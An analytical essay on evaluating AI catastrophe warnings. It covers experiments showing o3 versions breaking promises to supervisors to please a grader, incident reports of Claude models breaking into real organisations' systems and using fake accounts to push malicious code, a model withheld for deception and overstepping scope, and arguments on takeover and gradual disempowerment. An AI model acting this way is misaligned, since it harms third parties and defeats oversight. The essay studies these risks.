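A model that does what its developers want and a model that does what its grader rewards behave identically when the developers and the grader favor the same behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. Another learned the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it couldn't complete without a certain editing tool, and required it to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

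| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. When the documents said the grader rewarded honesty, the late version was more honest than the early one. A company that tested the late version in a setting where honesty seemed to earn a high score could easily have concluded that training had made the model more trustworthy.

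Højmark and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. The models' tendency to side with the grader over users, OpenAI's leaders or an invented European law also grew during training when the conflict was over neutral matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The results changed much less when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, so later versions weren't just better at absorbing documents in general. The method also worked on most models that the team had deliberately trained to please a known party, although a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

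The increase in o3 was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks and mixed on the other two. The versions also lacked the safety training that a released model receives. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (December 2026) reported a course project that repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model, and didn't find the effect. One small study of a different model doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always has this effect.

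These experiments support Linch's third step. They are also evidence for a more specific kind of misalignment than the one in the counting argument, because the unintended aim they detected is closely tied to the training process rather than drawn at random from all possible goals. It is less clear how dangerous such an aim would be. A system that aims only for a high score has reason to obey whoever controls the scoring, at least until it can take over the scoring itself. Højmark and colleagues mention such a takeover as an extreme case, but nobody observed one in these experiments.

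### Models that entered real systems

In 2026, Claude models also did real damage while pursuing tasks people had given them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which the models broke into outside organisations' computers during hacking tests. They had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

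Anthropic's explanation changed over the summer. In July, according to Forkast, it attributed the events more to the test set-up and how people had run it than to the models' alignment. In August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic still blamed poor operational security but added two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. In September it judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) reports that one model kept attacking after recognising that its target was probably real, while another stopped.

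The models may have been recklessly fixed on the task they had been given, or they may have had aims of their own and used the task as an opportunity. Both explanations predict break-ins, so the break-ins have a likelihood ratio near 1 between them. *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (Paganini, 2026) reports that in the worst of the four cases, Claude Mythos 5 spent hours trying to create accounts and find cryptocurrency. This happened during a hacking challenge, so it fits recklessness as well as a search for resources. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases. That somewhat favours recklessness, because a system with secret aims would have had more reason to hide what it was doing. The evidence is limited, however, because a system that thinks it is in a simulation may see nothing worth hiding.

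The search for further cases shows that finding nothing is informative only if the search could have found a case. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then searched about 481 million, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious. Since a Claude model might overlook behavior that another Claude model considers acceptable, the independent investigation Anthropic has arranged with METR should be more informative than another scan of the same kind.

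A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, is harder to attribute to a configuration error. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking challenge. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). With so few runs, the underlying rate for that challenge could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%, and the rate in ordinary use could be very different. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code. So the absence of concealment in the other four incidents doesn't mean the model never deceives.

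Newer models behaved better in AISI's follow-up tests. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason, which could be better training or greater awareness of being tested. The disagreement matters in light of the o3 experiments, because a model that behaves well when it expects a grader to reward good behaviour would also do better on such tests.

The incidents make it hard to deny that developers can't yet verify what their systems will do, but they provide little evidence about the later steps. None of these models tried to take control of a country or an army, and a break-in at a poorly protected company doesn't show that an AI system could defeat everyone at once. The strongest evidence for the takeover warning therefore supports the step that the short argument states most plainly. The steps it leaves out still rest mainly on reasoning about systems more capable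 than today's.

### The six claims of gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a danger that needs no sudden jump in AI abilities and no coordinated grab for power. They make six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems currently serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
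2. People keep these systems on course deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need human labour and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence will weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward harmful outcomes, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
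5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift together, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to meet their basic needs.

Much of the argument depends on the second claim. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American economic output, and about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour for over a century. Companies make things that people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials has a similar reason to educate its citizens and keep their support, and even a dictator needs people to staff the security services.

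AI could weaken these ties one after another. A company replaces its staff with AI because AI is cheaper, and competitors that keep their staff lose business. As wages shrink, the government relies more on taxing AI companies and has less reason to listen to voters. The companies spend part of their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. AI systems also produce more of what people read and watch, and become their advisers and companions, so handing decisions to AI can quickly come to seem normal. Voters and politicians then let companies replace more people, and the cycle continues.

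People might live comfortably for a long time while this happened. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay wealthy but control a shrinking share of the economy, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses can outbid them. The early stages could therefore look like success on measures such as economic growth.

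Of the six claims, the first three and the sixth are necessary. The fourth is not, because the systems could still drift simply by depending less on people. The fifth matters if a healthy institution could otherwise rescue a failing one. The case for takeover has at least as many steps when written out fully. The complexity of gradual disempowerment comes from the number of causes acting on one another.

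### Three safeguards or three points of failure

The economy, the state and culture could be separate safeguards, all of which must fail before people lose control. They could also be separate points of failure, any one of which would bring down the rest. The choice makes an enormous difference to the probability. Suppose that each has a 40% chance of ceasing to serve people:

- If any healthy system can rescue the others, and they fail independently, disempowerment has a 6% chance (0.4³).
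- If any healthy system can rescue the others, but they tend to fail for the same reason, the chance could be about 21%. This assumes that the shared cause has a 50% chance, and that each system fails 75% of the time if it is present and 5% of the time if it isn't.
- If one failure is enough to bring down the others, the chance is 78% (1 − 0.6³).

Kulveit and his co-authors have a good reason to expect a shared cause, since a falling need for people would affect all three systems. Whether one failure would spread depends on the strength of the feedback. Suppose people start with 100 points of influence and lose 10. If each loss leads to another half as large, the total loss approaches 20 points. If each loss is instead 10% larger than the one before, people lose everything by the eighth round. Kulveit and his co-authors describe the direction of these effects in detail, but their conclusion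 also depends on the size of the effects, which nobody has measured.

One critic asked why the three systems wouldn't keep one another healthy, given that they start out serving people fairly well. For example, voters who lose their jobs can elect a government that taxes AI companies. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that the systems could just as easily make one another worse. The example that worried the co-author most was the spread of the belief that people should quickly hand over power to AI. Neither side has evidence showing which effect would be stronger.

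Some of that evidence may already exist, because governments funded mainly by oil also depend less on their citizens' work and taxes. Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. A firm answer would be relevant to the third claim, although an oil state still needs people to run its police and army.

### Why listeners deflect the argument

Jan Kulveit has described several ways that people who take other AI risks seriously avoid engaging with this one. One resembles a shell game. When he explains that people may lose economic power, listeners answer that the state will redistribute wealth. When he explains why the state may stop listening, they answer that culture and democratic institutions will prevent it, and when he turns to culture, they suggest an economic or political solution. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but together they rely on whichever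 system isn't under discussion. In terms of the figures above, the listeners assume that the three systems fail independently.

He also describes a flinch, in which someone follows the argument about jobs and then turns to a technical detail, such as whether machines will ever outperform people at massage. Others equate the argument with a story they already know. Some alignment researchers say that aligned AI will solve the problem later, or that humanity is doomed anyway. Kulveit adds that AI companies have little to gain from asking where their work leads, and that it is hard to persuade funders to support a proposal spanning several disciplines. One researcher who read his account acknowledged wanting to dismiss gradual disempowerment because he had many ideas about technical alignment and none about this problem, though he also thought he had good reasons to continue his existing work.

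Kulveit calls this account subjective, and it should carry little weight as evidence that the argument is true, since people also change the subject when an argument is weak. A theory that explains why others disagree can make its supporters too comfortable, as Nguyen warned about conspiracy theories. The shell game is the most useful item on the list because anyone can check for it. If a listener says that the state will solve the problem, the speaker can ask whether the state would still have a reason to.

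The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's leading conferences, accepted the paper in 2025 as a position paper, a category for arguments rather than new results. One acceptance doesn't show how often conferences reject such work, but it does show that an argument with many interacting causes can pass formal review. Kulveit's complaint is mainly about what readers do after such work is accepted.

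### Whether aligned AI would be enough

The most common objection to the gradual disempowerment argument is that if AI systems do what their owners want, the owners can ask them how to invest, whom to vote for and which policies would keep people in control. One critic concluded that the convincing versions of the argument depend either on misaligned AI or on a few people seizing power, and that researchers already study both.

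Kulveit's answer depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that an AI system does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wishes tolerably well, he thinks disempowerment could still happen, because the developer would be a company or a government with its own interests. For example, an AI system that faithfully serves a government agency may protect the agency's budget against the citizens the agency is meant to serve. If "aligned" instead means that AI does what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection, he agrees that the problem disappears. A short reply such as "aligned AI would advise us" therefore leaves its most disputed assumption, the definition of "aligned", unstated.

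The critic asked why the officials in charge wouldn't notice what was happening and change the AI's instructions. Kulveit doubts that the people nominally in charge of large institutions control them even now. He points out that the British government does many things in the name of a king who has little say in them. Another reader thought this example helped the critics. British and French kings lost power through rebellions, executions and the threat of more, so the history looks more like the takeover that other researchers worry about than like a quiet drift.

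The debate about money followed a similar pattern. The critic suggested that people could keep their wealth by having AI invest for them. Kulveit replied that property is secure only as long as the state enforces it, so people without wages would depend more on the state. One of his co-authors explained that someone who loses their savings but can still work won't starve, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension might. The co-author also noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in the leading private AI companies. Another participant answered that the same rules would bar AI systems, so wealth would become concentrated among a few investors instead of passing to machines. That seems right, and it makes the danger more like the concentration of power that the critic had in mind.

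Critics also argue that if the process is gradual, people can deal with problems as they arise. A sudden takeover differs in that it may allow no second attempt. But noticing a problem isn't enough if everyone who acts on it loses out to competitors. A government might see that automation was weakening its citizens and still permit it for fear of falling behind a rival. One of the paper's authors said that even leaders who want to cooperate may fail to agree on how to divide the benefits, and that some would accept a century of wealth in exchange for letting AI control their assets afterwards. The critic granted that competition could lead people to hand over control even if they hadn't lost economic power first, but still thought the problem was handing it to misaligned AI.

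One critic considers gradual disempowerment about ten times less likely than AI takeover or an extreme concentration of power. Even if that is right, the danger isn't negligible. If those risks came to 20%, the risk of gradual disempowerment would be 2%, a large chance of permanently losing control. One of the authors objected on similar grounds to a comparison with the better-known risks, arguing that a danger only has to be plausible enough to be worth considering. The critic softened the wording in response.

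The experiments on o3 also affect this debate because a system that seeks high scores may give advice that its users will approve of instead of advice that protects their interests. People who depended on its advice would have trouble noticing. Evidence of misalignment therefore strengthens both warnings, so a funder shouldn't treat them as independent.

### The two warnings compared

Takeover is more familiar and easier to picture than gradual disempowerment, or more "legible" in Wei Dai's terms, but that is not evidence of how probable it is. The short version of gradual disempowerment is also simple. It says that institutions serve people because they need people, and will stop when that need ends. This summary is as easy to follow as Linch's, but it doesn't show how strong the feedback is, just as Linch's doesn't show what training favours.

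The argument about AI takeover has received better criticism than the one about gradual disempowerment. Able opponents have attacked it for years, and some of their objections, such as Belrose and Pope's, led people to abandon or repair parts of it. Other objections concern things researchers can now test. The gradual disempowerment argument has had thoughtful critics, but most work on AI. Kulveit estimated that fewer than ten economists took it seriously, so the specialists most likely to find a mistake in its claims about markets and governments have rarely examined those claims.

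On this evidence, the premise that developers can't yet reliably control what their AI systems pursue is well supported, but the claim that extinction is nearly certain is not. Gradual disempowerment is a plausible danger of uncertain size. The weakest part of the argument for it is the claim about how strong the feedback is, and a reviewer who rejected the argument just because the danger has many causes would miss that.

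| Check | Takeover by misaligned AI | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Steps and routes | Four stated steps, with several more left to the reader; many systems could each provide a route | Four or five required steps; the three institutions may be safeguards or points of failure |
| Support from evidence | Good for unintended behaviour and mixed for reward-seeking; little direct evidence that AI could defeat humanity | Good for institutions' present need for people; little on what happens when that need ends |
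| Ease of understanding | High, with one main cause and a familiar story | Lower in full, though a two-sentence version is easy to follow |
| Quality of criticism received | Years of specific objections, some of them tested | Serious objections, but few from economists or political scientists |
| What would make it more likely | Several developers find that reward-seeking or concealment grows with training and survives safety training | Where institutions need people less, they also respond to them less, and attempts to reverse this fail |
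| What would make it less likely | Tests able to detect hidden aims keep finding none as models improve | People keep their income and political influence as AI takes over more work |

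## Changing what a research programme studies and funds

A research programme has to divide its budget among many warnings, including some that hardly anyone has examined. In November 2025 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, argued that people put too much work into the problems that are easiest to understand.

### Dai's case for obscure problems

The argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* runs as follows:

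1. Company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or let others deploy it, while a safety problem they understand remains open.
2. Research that solves such a problem therefore brings deployment forward.
3. Earlier deployment leaves less time for problems that leaders don't understand, and those problems won't make anyone wait.
4. Working directly on an obscure problem avoids this cost, but researchers are unlikely to solve it and get developers to adopt the solution while decision-makers don't see the need.
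5. The most valuable work is therefore to make obscure problems understandable, so that leaders wait for those too.

Suppose the known problems will take four more years to solve and an obscure one will take six. Leaders who don't understand the obscure problem deploy after four years, two years too early. If a funder doubles the speed of work on the known problems, leaders deploy after two years, four years too early. If someone explains the obscure problem to them instead, they wait six years. This is why Dai considers making a problem well understood almost as good as solving it.

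He accepts the awkward consequence that once a problem is well understood, the people working on it should ideally move to one that is still obscure. A commenter replied that understanding usually spreads gradually, and that working on a half-understood problem may be a good way to explain it.

In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai lists about 25 problems. AI could give people enormous power, perhaps over space colonies or virtual worlds, which might corrupt their values or reveal how bad those values already were. AI systems could manipulate people without anyone intending it. Human morality may often come from competition for status, which exaggerates arbitrary values, so a system that faithfully served people's moral views might still do terrible things. AI systems may also be too bad at philosophy to help with safety research or to avoid catastrophic philosophical mistakes later.

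Dai writes that some of these problems have become better understood, perhaps partly through his efforts, but he doesn't say which. A dated list of problems that leaders had come to understand would be the most direct test of his strategy. He singles out AI's competence at philosophy as still largely obscure, and he discussed it again in a June 2026 interview, Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*.

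### Whether leaders wait

Several commenters doubted that known problems make leaders wait at all. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push companies into deploying a system even if researchers had clearly shown that it had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe.

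If leaders don't wait, Dai's conclusion can reverse. Suppose a project would solve a known problem. If leaders would otherwise have deployed without a solution, the project removes 2 percentage points of catastrophic risk. If they would have waited for a solution anyway, it removes nothing, but it brings deployment forward and so adds 3 points of risk from obscure problems. If *p* is the chance that they would have waited:

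net reduction in risk = 2 × (1 − p) − 3 × p = 2 − 5p

With these invented figures, the project helps if *p* is below 40% and does harm if it is above.

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are some of the best evidence about *p*. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked without checking with them. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting its actions. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

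So leaders do sometimes hold back a model over a problem they understand, which counts against the commenters' strongest claims. But OpenAI had released GPT-6.1's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at the start of September despite remaining failures and limits to monitoring, which it acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra was also the first model OpenAI judged to have reached its "critical" threshold for hacking ability. Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company slowed the release to add safety testing, then launched the model but limited its strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

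Withholding GPT-6.1 was also easier than withholding a company's only advanced model, because customers could keep using GPT-6, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Political pressure may have contributed too. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while technology companies faced new demands for accountability (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). A single decision by a company under that much scrutiny can't establish how other companies would behave.

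The training pause that OpenAI began that summer fits Dai's second step better. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company stopped some training for two weeks after the security incident, held back certain larger runs for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. Dealing with a known problem let the work resume. However, OpenAI's response included stronger isolation and wider monitoring, which could also limit the damage from problems nobody has thought of. Dai's argument is strongest against a fix that only removes one known symptom.

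When a commenter said that known problems often don't delay releases, Dai answered that his argument still applies to the problems that do. This makes the argument easier to defend but much narrower. Dai had felt uneasy about Carlsmith joining Anthropic to work on alignment. Another commenter replied that a mediocre model specification, the document describing how Anthropic's models should behave, would never make the company slow down. If so, Carlsmith could improve the specification without bringing deployment forward.

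Dai's narrower argument also implies that work to stop models from deceiving people or exceeding instructions is suspect, since it clears the way for a release. Many researchers would find this hard to accept, because these behaviours, which stopped the release of GPT-6.1, are central to the argument that AI could take over. A funder who accepts Dai's reasoning can still pay for better tests of these behaviours, as exposing more failures gives leaders more reason to wait.

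### Obscure or merely unimportant

Some problems may be obscure because they don't matter much. One critic argued that explaining a problem clearly is roughly the same as describing how it could lead to catastrophe. The longer people have discussed a problem without producing such a description, the more likely it is that none exists. The critic suggested recording how much time people spend trying to produce one.

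How strongly a failure to explain a problem clearly counts against the problem being real depends on how likely the attempt was to succeed. Suppose a serious attempt produces a clear and convincing account for 50% of real problems and 20% of unreal ones, because people can write convincing stories about dangers that don't exist. Each failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63, and three independent failures would lower the probability that a problem is real from 20% to about 6%. If nobody has made a serious attempt, the lack of a clear account is hardly evidence against the problem.

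Why a problem is obscure also matters. Another commenter listed four possible reasons: it affects only future systems, it takes a lot of background to understand, people have the wrong picture of current systems, or it is emotionally or politically inconvenient. Needing a lot of background can be a reason for doubt if it means the argument has many steps. The other three reasons explain why people overlook a problem without making it less likely to be real.

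Critics also asked which of Dai's problems people have to solve now. If developers could build an AI system that accepts correction, people might leave the hard philosophical questions until later. Dai worries that the moral views of the people who decide on the corrections could be the danger. For each problem, a funder can ask whether people could undo a mistake made before the problem is solved. Philosophical questions about influencing other universes can probably wait, but if AI systems are already changing the values of the people who supervise them, waiting could make the problem harder to notice.

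### Known problems as stepping stones

Paul Christiano defends work on known problems for a different reason. From 2017 he helped OpenAI develop *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He expected the method to have problems, partly because people can't always tell whether an answer is good. But he thought researchers needed a working version before they could make much progress on its successors. Some more ambitious methods use the same techniques. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges the result. It is also hard to interest researchers in the subtle flaws of a method that nobody has built.

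Dai responds by questioning how much the harder problems depend on the easier ones, and asks whether there are even more obscure problems that would be safer to work on. A commenter on his post worried instead that work on known problems often makes the obscure ones worse, and gave RLHF as the main example. The o3 experiments support both Christiano and this commenter. Researchers could detect reward-seeking only because someone had trained models with reinforcement learning, but the same training could have hidden it from a less careful test.

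People disagree about how much RLHF sped up the arrival of powerful AI, and no one can test what would have happened without it. Christiano's wild guess is that his work at OpenAI sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was doing it, and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. One critic credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and compared ChatGPT's effect to that of about $10 billion in extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano answered that ordinary training on good example conversations would have worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed RLHF anyway.

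When applicants say that work on today's models will help with a harder problem, a funder can at least find out whether they plan to move on to that problem. The funder can ask them to name it, explain what result would let them start on it, and say when they expect to switch. If they apply three times to improve the same method and their plans never include the harder problem, the funder should stop counting help with that problem as a benefit.

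### The price of a study

A reviewer who writes "not shown" has answered a question about belief. Whether to study the claim depends on costs and benefits, so a study can be worthwhile even if the claim is probably false. If it costs 1 unit and, should the risk be real, saves 20, it pays on average when:

20 × p > 1, so p > 5%

Here *p* is the probability that the risk is real. Suppose that delaying a release would also prevent a loss of 20 units if the risk is real, but would cause a loss of 10 units either way. The delay is worthwhile only if *p* is above 50%. A company that thinks the risk has an 8% chance of being real should therefore fund the study but not delay the release.

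The saving of 20 has to allow for everything that could go wrong between the study and the benefit. Say preventing the harm is worth 100 units, the study has a 50% chance of detecting a real risk, and leaders have a 40% chance of acting on what it finds:

100 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 20

If leaders don't understand the problem and so would act only 10% of the time, the saving falls to 5 and the threshold rises to 20%. Explaining a problem to leaders can therefore make research on it worth funding, which supports Dai's fourth step.

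Clearing the threshold doesn't guarantee funding. In the invented filter, rejected simple claims still had about a 10% chance of being true and rejected complex ones about 8%, so both deserve study. But there are about 155 rejected claims, and 100 units can't fund full studies of them all. Each unit spent on a simple claim saves 2 on average, compared with 1.6 for a complex one, so a funder who follows these figures strictly will study all 62 simple claims before any complex ones.

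That order depends on the savings being equal. If the complex risk would do 30% more harm, studying it saves slightly more per unit. The same is true if earlier work on the simple risk means that one more study would save only 15 units instead of 20. Few people can estimate such probabilities precisely enough to tell 8% from 10%, so a funder has good reason to spread the money instead of ranking claims by such small differences.

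Small preliminary studies make the conflict less severe. Suppose each costs 0.1 units and rules out half of the false claims but none of the true ones. Of 100 complex claims, 8 are true and 92 false, so 54 go on to a full study. The average cost per claim falls from 1 unit to 0.64 for complex claims and 0.65 for simple ones. The funder could then examine all 155 rejected claims for almost exactly 100 units. Real preliminary studies will miss some true risks, but they can still be better than ignoring 55 claims.

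### Five changes to review and funding

The easiest change is to record why reviewers rejected each claim. Suppose a funder turns down 100 warnings: 35 because the money ran out, 30 because nobody had enough evidence, 20 because they were unclear, 10 because evidence counted against them and 5 because little was at stake. There is strong reason to disbelieve only the 10 with evidence against them, but without a record all 100 look equally discredited. The main drawback is that reviewers don't always know their own reasons, so one who dislikes complicated arguments may sincerely write "insufficient evidence".

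Rejected claims are worth revisiting because evidence changes, and records make this easier. A reviewer who dismissed reward-seeking as speculation a few years ago would have good reason to reconsider after the o3 experiments. But rereading every claim on a fixed schedule soon takes a lot of time. If a funder rejects 150 claims a year and rereads each one every two years, after a decade it will be rereading about 750 a year. It would do better to ask each reviewer to name an observation that would justify reconsidering the claim, and to schedule rereading only for the claims with the most at stake. A different reviewer should do the rereading, since the first has a reason to defend the original decision.

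Reviewing importance and evidence separately would keep a whole proposal from being rejected because of one weak step. One panel assumes that the claim is true and estimates how much a study could achieve. Another judges how well the evidence supports the claim. If a claim scores high on importance and low on evidence, the funder can pay for a study, while a company would need a high score on both before taking an expensive precaution. Nearly every warning about AI catastrophe would get the maximum importance score if the first panel asked only how bad the outcome would be, so it should ask what a study might change, and for whom. Two panels also need more time from good reviewers, who are already short of it.

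A funder could also pay people to restate obscure arguments, which is the measure closest to Dai's own proposal. He thinks the main weakness of his efforts is that they have had little reach beyond LessWrong, and that someone better at public communication could achieve much more. A restatement costs far less than a research project, and writing out each step may expose a hidden assumption. But clear writing and repetition can also make false claims more believable. The funder should therefore have the original author check that the new version keeps every condition, pay a critic to answer it, and have a few arguments that specialists have already refuted restated in the same way. If readers come to believe the refuted arguments just as readily as the others, the restatements are persuading them without improving their understanding.

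The most direct remedy is to reserve part of the budget for complex claims. In the example, a funder with 50 units to spend saves 100 units by studying only simple claims, or 96 if it reserves 10 of the 50 for complex ones. That loss is small if the 8% might be an underestimate. The American medical proposals that were funded only because of the 2009 stimulus suggest that the reserved share needn't be wasted.

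The funder should choose some of the reserved projects by lottery from all the rejected claims that meet a basic standard. Their results would help it estimate how many true claims its reviewers miss, which it can't learn from projects that the same reviewers picked. It will need to fund many of these projects before judging the results. If each claim has an 8% chance of being true, there is a 19% chance that 20 projects find no true claims (0.92²⁰). With 50 projects, the chance is below 2%.

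Each measure can also fail while appearing to work:

| Change | How it could fail | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Recording reasons | Reviewers choose whichever reason is hardest to dispute | Two reviewers who reject the same claim usually give different reasons |
| Revisiting rejected claims | Reviewers copy the old verdict | Verdicts stay the same even after the missing evidence has appeared |
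| Separate review | Doubts about the proof lower the score for importance | The two scores nearly always rise and fall together |
| Paying for restatement | Writers make arguments shorter by dropping necessary steps | Readers are more convinced but can't name the weakest step |
| Reserved share | Applicants relabel ordinary projects as complex | Most of the funded projects would have passed normal review |

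No funder has published a test of these measures on AI safety research, so the record of reasons would be a sensible place to start, because it takes little effort and provides the data for judging the other measures.

### Problems nobody has raised

All five changes need someone to submit a claim first. Dai suggests it may be more effective to convince leaders that there are probably important problems neither they nor their advisers understand. They would then see the risk of making a major decision just because the known problems look solved.

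Any release might have a serious problem that no test has looked for. That argument alone can't help a company decide which release to delay, because it applies equally to all of them. The company could estimate the risk by counting how many past releases turned out to have such a problem. If 4 of the last 20 did, 20% is a reasonable starting estimate for the next one. The company could use that figure to decide how slowly to widen access and how much to spend on monitoring.

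Developers could include their count of past surprises in the structured safety documentation that OpenAI has proposed, along with the warnings they had rejected and their reasons. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day OpenAI confirmed that it was shelving GPT-6.1, argues that developers should have to produce this documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The proposal is modelled on the *safety case*, an evidence-based argument about risk that other safety-critical industries use, although OpenAI acknowledges that it will be hard to make one as rigorous for AI as for aviation. The count would still miss slow harms such as gradual disempowerment, because nobody could trace them to a single release.
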